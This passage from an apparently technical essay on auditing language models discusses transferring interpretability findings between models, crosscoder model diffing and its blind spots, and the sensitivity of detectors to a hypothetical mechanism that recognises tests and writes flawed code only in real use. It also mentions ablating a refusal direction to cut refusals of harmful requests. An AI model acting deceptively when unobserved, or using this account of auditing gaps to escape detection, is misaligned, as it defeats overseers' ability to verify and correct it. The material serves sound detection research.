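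The measure also depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most, so two layers could have low overall similarity and still share a direction that varies little but matters a great deal. The direction for correct answers carried over well three-quarters of the way through the models, late enough that one might have expected it to carry over poorly.

Usama and Chang also tested whether a detector carries over from one model to another. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% expected from always giving the more common verdict. When they removed the information that such a classifier relies on, only 1.5% of the models' answers changed, or 5.5% in a version of the test with more questions. So a model can contain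 information that hardly affects its answers. If a detector for M responds in B, the auditor still has to intervene in B to find out whether what it detected affects the code.

### Comparing a model with its descendant

When the developer makes B by training A further, the auditor could try to examine only what changed, which researchers call model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to how programmers review a new version of a program by reading only the changes.

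The comparison is helpful, but it makes changes in a network seem a little easier to examine than they are. A programmer's list of changes contains every altered line, and programmers can read it. Subtracting A's weights from B's gives an equally complete list for a network, but nobody can read it. To get something readable, researchers have to compare activations on a sample of text, and they lose the guarantee that the list is complete.

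The usual tool is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for both networks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works. On each input, the crosscoder gives every entry j in the dictionary a single strength zⱼ. It then rebuilds the activations of both networks from the same strengths, but with different directions:

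h_A ≈ Σ zⱼaⱼ and h_B ≈ Σ zⱼbⱼ.

If aⱼ and bⱼ have similar lengths, the entry is useful for describing both networks. If aⱼ is close to zero and bⱼ isn't, the further training seems to have added the entry.

An entry can look new in B even when A has the same concept. The original crosscoder adds a penalty of zⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖) for each entry, which can push aⱼ to zero if the concept is weaker in A than in B. The concept is then missing from the crosscoder's description of A.

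The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two entries. Suppose the concept has a strength of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each network. A single shared entry adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Separate entries for A and B add 1 each, for the same total, so the penalty does not favor the accurate description. If the crosscoder splits the concept, an auditor would see one concept disappear and another appear, although both networks contain the same concept.

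Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, a small Google model. With the original method, 3,176 entries appeared to be new in the chat version, but many were artefacts of these two kinds. The problem largely went away when they limited the number of entries that could be active at once instead of penalising their lengths, because a split concept then takes up two places instead of one. Barez and colleagues warn that false alarms may remain, because further training can rotate the direction for an old concept, and current dictionaries can't tell a rotated feature from a new one.

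These artefacts exaggerate the difference between two networks, which wastes an auditor's time but doesn't hide anything. Missing a real change is much worse for a claim of absence. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that ordinary crosscoders miss real changes when the further training is narrow. A crosscoder learns to rebuild activations accurately, and common features shared by both networks contribute most to accuracy. A small change that matters only in rare situations contributes almost nothing, so the crosscoder tends to use its limited number of features for other things.

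They changed the method to reserve part of the dictionary for differences between the two networks, penalise errors in predicting how the networks' activations differ, and train partly on text that each network wrote in response to the same sort of prompt. They tested it on ten models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, each of which had gained a specific peculiarity through narrow further training. One concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and others treated a false claim as true or gave misaligned answers. In every case, the new method found features that changed the relevant behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. Earlier crosscoders did not find features with comparable effects.

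The new method is an improvement, but all ten models had a peculiarity, so the experiment doesn't show what a comparison looks like when training added nothing unusual. The method also relies on differences between the two networks on ordinary prompts, and M might cause few of these because it is inactive unless it detects real use.

Chance affects the results as well. Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted crosscoders to compare networks with different designs, and used them on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They found a feature in Qwen that controlled whether the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. When they repeated the training with different settings and random seeds, the Qwen feature appeared every time, the Llama feature appeared in four runs out of five, and some narrower features about Chinese politics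 appeared in only two or three. An auditor who trained only one crosscoder could easily have missed the features that didn't always appear, and would have had no sign that they were missing.

The paper recommends the method as a first screening, followed by other checks. Most of the features it marked as belonging to only one network did not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. The paper also notes that a feature can be exclusive to Qwen even if Llama has the same concept, because exclusivity here refers to how a network represents a concept.

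### What a clean comparison would license

Even a perfect comparison of features would support only the claim that the further training added no mechanism of kind M. If A already had such a mechanism, B probably has it too, and it will appear in the crosscoder as a shared feature. The comparison therefore won't reveal a mechanism that the audit of A missed.

In the earlier example of further training, B had a risk of about 5% after a clean but imperfect audit of A, including a 1% chance that the training created M. Suppose the developer then compares A with B, using a method that would detect a newly created M 60% of the time, and finds nothing. The chance that the training created M falls from 1% to about 0.4%, but B's total risk falls only to about 4.5%, because most of it comes from the chance that the audit missed M in A. If the audit of A had been perfect, the same comparison would have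 reduced B's total risk from 1% to 0.4%.

The small remaining risk also builds up if a developer relies on comparisons for many updates in a row, reaching about 4% after ten independent updates. At some point, auditing the latest model from the beginning would be better.

Training can also make a network use something it already had. Kassem and colleagues cite evidence that directions controlling misaligned behaviour can exist in a model before fine-tuning but become reliably active only afterwards. Suppose A can recognise a test and can also write flawed code, but nothing connects the two abilities. Further training might connect them without creating any new features. B would then have M, which A lacked, but a list of new features would be empty. The auditor would have to compare the circuits as well.

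Developers have already used comparisons like these on real products. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used model diffing for the 2025 system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. Model diffing was used to track how the model's tendency to act on signs of being evaluated emerged during training. That tendency is close to the first half of M. Researchers already suspected it and were following it through successive versions of one model, which is what these tools currently do best.

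### What a detector's silence shows

An auditor who finds a dangerous mechanism in one network can use it to build a detector and test a second network. This may be the most useful thing a positive finding provides. But if the detector doesn't respond, the auditor has to defend a new claim that the mechanism is absent, and the strength of that claim depends on how sensitive the detector is to whatever form the mechanism would take in the second network.

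If none of the prompts used to fit the map make A's activations vary along the direction for M, the map sends the detector to zero, and the detector will not fire in B whether or not B contains M. The auditor can check for this in advance, because computing the coverage score requires no information about M in B. An auditor who has a prompt that activates M in A can also add similar prompts to the fitting data.

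Armstrong and colleagues ran into a different technical problem with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Removing the model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests to 13%, but the directions they carried over from other models with the better map achieved only 4% to 13% of that effect. This was because they had rescaled all activations to the same length before building the carried directions, which doesn't work for this tool in this model. Someone who had only the carried directions could have wrongly concluded that Phi-3-mini has no refusal direction.

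M is harder to detect in B if it takes a different form there. Suppose the detector catches 95% of mechanisms that work like A's and 10% of those that don't, and gives a false alarm in 1% of networks without M. As in the earlier example, the audit has reported M in A, and B has an even chance of sharing A's realization. Before the auditor runs the detector on B, the probability that B has M is about 0.48. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that B shares A's mechanism. The other 0.05 comes from the possibility that B developed M independently, which we assume would give it a different form.

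If the detector is silent, the calculation is:

- B shares A's mechanism and the detector missed it: 0.435 × 0.05 ≈ 0.022;
- B has a different version and the detector missed it: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045;
- B doesn't have M: 0.515 × 0.99 ≈ 0.510.

If the detector stays silent on B, the probability that B has M is (0.022 + 0.045)/(0.022 + 0.045 + 0.510), or about 0.12. That is well below 0.48, but still slightly above the 0.10 for a network about which the developer knew nothing. Two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from versions of M that don't work like A's, and making the detector better at recognising A's version would do little to reduce that part.

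To know how sensitive the detector is to other versions of M, the auditor has to know what those versions might be, which is the extrapolator's circle again. The auditor can partly get around this by making copies of B, training each to have a different version of M, and counting how many the detector catches. This would measure the detector's sensitivity in B, but only to planted versions that somebody had thought of.

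### Measuring how well a clean result transfers

All of these transfer experiments began with a positive finding. To measure how well clean results transfer, researchers would need many pairs of networks and a mechanism whose presence they could check without relying on the audit. They could choose a harmless behaviour with a known trigger, which a training recipe produces in about one network in ten. One team would audit network A in each pair without knowing the trigger, and another would use the trigger to check whether network B had the mechanism. They could then compare how often B has the mechanism after a clean audit of A with how often it occurs overall. To cover both kinds of successor, half of the pairs could come from separate training runs and the other half could be models before and after further training.

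With the earlier numbers, about 186 of 200 pairs from separate training runs would have a clean audit of A, and about 14 would have a positive one. Among the 186, we should expect about 13 successors to have the mechanism if r is 0.5 and about 19 if r is 0. Chance alone would typically move these counts by about four, so we could not reliably tell the two cases apart from these pairs. The 14 pairs with a positive audit would be more informative despite being so few, because about seven of the successors should have the mechanism if r is 0.5 and only one or two if r is 0.

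Two hundred pairs would therefore be enough to measure roughly how positive findings transfer, but measuring how clean results transfer would take closer to a thousand. Researchers could train that many very small networks, but r may be quite different in large language models.
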